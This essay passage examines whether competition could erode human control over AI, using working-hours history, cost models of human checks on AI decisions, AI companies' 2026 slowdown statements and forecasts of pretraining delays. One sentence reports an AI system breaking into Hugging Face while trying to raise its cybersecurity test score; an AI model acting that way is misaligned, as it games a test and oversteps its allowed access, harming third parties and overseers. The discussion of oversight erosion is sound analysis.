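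The mechanisms are plausible, but the paper has little data on how strong they are. Rentier states are the closest thing to a test, and their outcomes vary. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive when a state needs less tax from its people. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, and every country still needs its people in at least one of these roles.

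### The inference from working hours

Working hours seem to offer a historical precedent for the claim about competition. The argument would run as follows:

1. People wanted more free time.
2. Technology made it affordable.
3. Competition prevented them from taking it.
4. Competition can therefore also override a shared wish to keep people in control of AI.

The first premise is hard to test because the answer depends on what people would have to give up. Staff in four-day-week trials were happier with an extra day off, but they kept their full pay. Lawyers gave conflicting answers about trading pay for time, and the job choices of workers in Washington State suggest that most would rather work longer at their current wage.

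The argument depends on how people would answer if everyone's hours fell together, and none of this shows that. The closest evidence comes from the Kellogg's workers, who voted for a six-hour day after the war but gradually gave it up. Their wish for free time was real, but it was not strong enough to last once other people had more to spend. The safer conclusion is that some people wanted much more free time, while many others wanted a little more or preferred the money.

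The second premise is true on average, because productivity grew enough to allow much shorter hours at a higher income. It is less true of people whose pay barely rose or whose rent rose as fast as their pay.

The third premise is only partly true. Competition between workers seems to lengthen hours in professions such as law and consulting. But German hours fell far below American ones even though firms in both countries competed throughout. Laws and union agreements account for much of the difference.

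The record supports the claim that people competing for rank find it hard to hold back alone, but not a general rule that competition overrides what people want. Competitors can hold back together if everyone follows the same rule and can see that the others are following it, as the consultants who took one free evening a week did.

### Why restraint may be harder with AI

Even if competition had rarely kept working hours long, it could still undermine human control of AI, because restraint would be a greater competitive disadvantage. A worker who wants a shorter week can keep her employer competitive by accepting less pay. People who want to keep checking what AI does usually can't offset the disadvantage in a similar way.

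Suppose AI can settle an insurance claim for $0.50, and a person paid $40 an hour needs six minutes to check the result. Checking adds $4, so an insurer that checks every claim spends $4.50 on each, while a rival that checks none spends $0.50. Even if the staff accepted half pay, the first insurer would still spend $2.50 per claim, five times as much as its rival.

The careful insurer may come out ahead if checking prevents expensive mistakes. Let $p$ be the share of claims the AI gets wrong, $D$ the cost of a mistake to the insurer and $c$ the cost of a check. If checks catch every mistake, they pay for themselves when

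$$pD > c.$$

If one claim in 100 is wrong and each mistake costs the insurer $500, mistakes cost an average of $5 per claim, so it is worth spending $4 per claim on checks that prevent them. If the AI improves until only one claim in 1,000 is wrong, mistakes cost $0.50 per claim and the checks cost more than they save. The same is true if customers bear most of the cost of mistakes. Competition therefore leads companies to remove human checks first where AI is reliable or where its mistakes hurt someone else. A law that makes insurers pay for their mistakes can change the result without a ban.

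No such calculation includes the effect on society as a whole. A lawyer who works every evening bears much of the harm herself, but when one insurer stops checking claims, people's overall influence over the economy shrinks by a tiny amount and everyone shares the loss. The insurer therefore has almost no reason to consider that loss. This is an important way AI could be worse than the race for promotion.

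People may also lose the means they used to win shorter hours. Strikes worked because a stopped factory cost its owner money, and workers won most when they were hard to replace, as in the boom around 1919. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose this leverage once employers can use AI instead. Consumer boycotts would also hurt companies less if households accounted for a smaller share of spending. Without this pressure, people would have to rely mainly on votes and laws.

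Votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies pay them large sums, partly because they vote and partly because younger people expect to retire one day. This is a good reason to doubt that people lose all influence when they stop working. But pensioners depend on workers to pay the taxes and officials to send out the money. If AI replaced those workers and officials, pensioners' votes would count only as long as whoever controlled the AI respected elections.

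### How saved time could become lost control

People could also lose control while keeping their jobs, if they approve so many AI recommendations that they no longer really make the decisions. For example, an official might decide 20 benefit applications in an eight-hour day, spending 24 minutes on each. If AI then starts to read the documents and recommend decisions, her office might expect her to handle 160 a day, which leaves three minutes for each. That is enough time to read the recommendation and stop anything that looks strange, but not to read the documents, so the AI would make most of the decisions she signs.

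In the notation of the rebound formula, an office that makes $Q$ decisions in $L = Q/a$ hours spends $1/a$ hours on each. When AI multiplies output per hour by $g$, this becomes

$$\frac{L_{\text{new}}}{Q_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{ga}.$$

The formula doesn't include the elasticity of demand, so the official has three minutes per application whether her office handles eight times as many applications, dismisses seven of every eight officials, or lets everyone go home after an hour. Shorter working hours would therefore not have kept her in control. She stays in control only if she spends some of the saved time on checking, so output per hour rises by less than it could.

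It is hard to infer anything about control directly from working hours. A society could turn every productivity gain into leisure and still hand its decisions to AI, or it could keep the 40-hour week and use the time to examine those decisions closely. But competition affects both hours and control. An official who approves 60 applications a day while her colleagues approve 160 will look slow, just as someone who leaves at five looks less committed.

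Less time per decision doesn't always mean less control. Suppose the official picks 20 of the day's 160 applications at random and spends 12 minutes on each, which takes half her day. If the AI wrongly rejects 5 percent of applicants because it misreads one rule, she has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one such case that day:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Over a five-day week, the chance is more than 99 percent. She can then have the rule corrected for everyone, which she could hardly have done when she saw only her own 20 cases.

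But in this example the AI wrongly rejects eight people a day, and her sample catches only one of them on average. The others lose their benefits unless she reviews old cases. Sampling also works only if she can recognize a mistake. If she and her colleagues stop deciding applications themselves, they may gradually lose that ability, and new officials may never develop it.

The same thing could happen at the top of government. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who formally make decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A minister who can judge this advice only by asking another AI has less control in practice than under the constitution, even if better advice makes the minister more effective.

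The evidence that people already check less is indirect and mixed. Nearly half of Danish chatbot users said the quality of their work had improved, so they may have spent some of the saved time working more carefully. At the technology company that Ranganathan and Ye observed, engineers checked what colleagues had produced with AI. But managers in the old spreadsheet experiments thought they had planned better when they had not, which suggests that people can feel more in control than they are.

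These studies did not measure how long people spend on each AI recommendation or how many mistakes they catch. An employer could measure both by timing approvals and inserting known mistakes to see how many its staff find. If the share they find falls as the number of decisions grows, people are shifting from making decisions to approving the AI's. Kulveit and colleagues suggest broader measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. Until there are a few years of such figures, the idea that people lose control as AI saves them time remains a reasonable guess.

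### AI companies that say they want to slow down

AI developers are a useful current case because several of their leaders have said publicly that AI should advance more slowly. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

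Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the game between Ana and Ben. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but fears losing ground if it slows down alone. Still, a company can stop for a while when it is alarmed enough. OpenAI had paused its own training that summer, after an AI system trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

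In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress to give companies' work on preventing risks time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Within a week, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies. They argue that rivals break antitrust law if they agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition, because consumers then get less for their money. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. But if they win, the companies could lawfully slow down only independently unless the government stepped in, and according to the July statement, competition discourages a company from slowing down alone.

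Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for conversations about safety. Altman said companies did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley ruled out an exemption, arguing that such powerful companies could use it to collude. President Trump rejected calls for regulation. Hours laws helped workers by limiting how they could compete with one another, but antitrust law may stop AI companies from agreeing to similar limits. Hawley's worry is reasonable, though, because companies that agree to slow down could use the agreement to keep out new rivals.

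At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

### What a six-week delay achieves

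On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay, which no safety incident had forced, was meant to give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what people want). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

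StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the pause could halve its lead. The delay is therefore some evidence that a company can hold back despite competition.

The delay may do little to slow AI as a whole. Using a model, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

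The forecasters expect more from a different measure, a waiting period before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try this for 14 days, and Amodei suggests that a law could require 60 to 90. The estimated median delays are:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
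| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day period by 126. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures come from the same AI Futures Project model, so they aren't independent evidence for it. A different model of how AI speeds up research could give quite different numbers.

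All these delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably require an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than that. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The consultants' free evenings also relied on predictable, shared limits rather than ad hoc decisions.

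The wish to slow down may not be shared, so this does not prove that competition overrides it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei opposes a complete pause because he wants the benefits of AI and does not want authoritarian states to build it first. Even without commercial rivals, he might want to go faster than Lifland would. Others doubt that AI companies want to slow down at all. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think an earlier proposal from Anthropic was a genuine call to slow down.

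Amodei also argues that competition can encourage caution. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, so it deserves some skepticism. But the effect he describes resembles what happened with working hours, where employers who needed staff had to offer better conditions. Both depend on workers being scarce, so if AI could do the research, companies would have less reason to care what job candidates think.

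### Would people simply let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the gradual disempowerment hypothesis leaves out resistance. He argues that it treats technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, each loss of influence makes the next one more likely. Jedlička also expects forces in the other direction, because people who lose jobs or status form movements that change how a society uses the technology.

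Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America went on strike for rules on AI. The people now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier workers were. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger labor protection than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over companies, so he thinks a single worldwide loss of influence is unlikely.

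The history of working hours supports much of Jedlička's argument. Movements for shorter hours failed for decades before changing the law in many countries, and the results differed widely between countries with similar technology. But his examples are less encouraging than they look. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the striking writers had leverage because studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect governments to use AI to predict and stop unrest, and Jedlička's historical cases can't show whether protest would work against such a government.

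Jedlička still sees danger, because he thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself set off major conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who lose from it. If he is right, the loss of control would be less gradual, and possibly more violent, than the hypothesis implies.

Another objection is that people could largely avoid the problem if every AI system reliably did what its user wanted. They could ask their AI where a policy would lead and reject any that would take away their influence. This would help, especially against changes that would otherwise go unnoticed. But companies and governments run many of the most important AI systems, and they may want different things from the public. Good advice is also not enough in a game like Ana and Ben's, where both stay late even though they already know they would be better off if both went home.

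### Do institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on people and organizations than on what AI can do. Even if AI finds a new drug quickly, clinical trials still take years. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They also want society to become better at withstanding harm from AI, which they consider the most neglected defense.

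Office computers fit this view, since firms gained much more from them when they also reorganized their work, which took years. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, agrees that institutions are slow but sees this as a danger. He compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. People have time to respond if AI spreads through the economy slowly, but if it spreads quickly, institutions will be making rules for systems that companies have already replaced.

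A slow pace of change doesn't by itself refute Kulveit and colleagues, because their argument doesn't depend on speed. If each year a few more firms stop checking AI decisions because checking costs too much, people could lose their influence just as surely in 50 years as in five. The extra time helps only if they use it, for example to pass liability laws or spread ownership of AI while employers still need workers and strikes still work.

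Institutional reform could also speed up the loss of control. Many of the delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe exist because a person has to examine something before it goes ahead. They want faster drug testing, and ask what prevents researchers from testing drugs in computer simulations. Patients would benefit if that worked, but researchers and regulators use the slow trials to decide which drugs are safe enough to sell. They would keep that role in a faster system only if its designers left them enough time to dispute the simulation's results.
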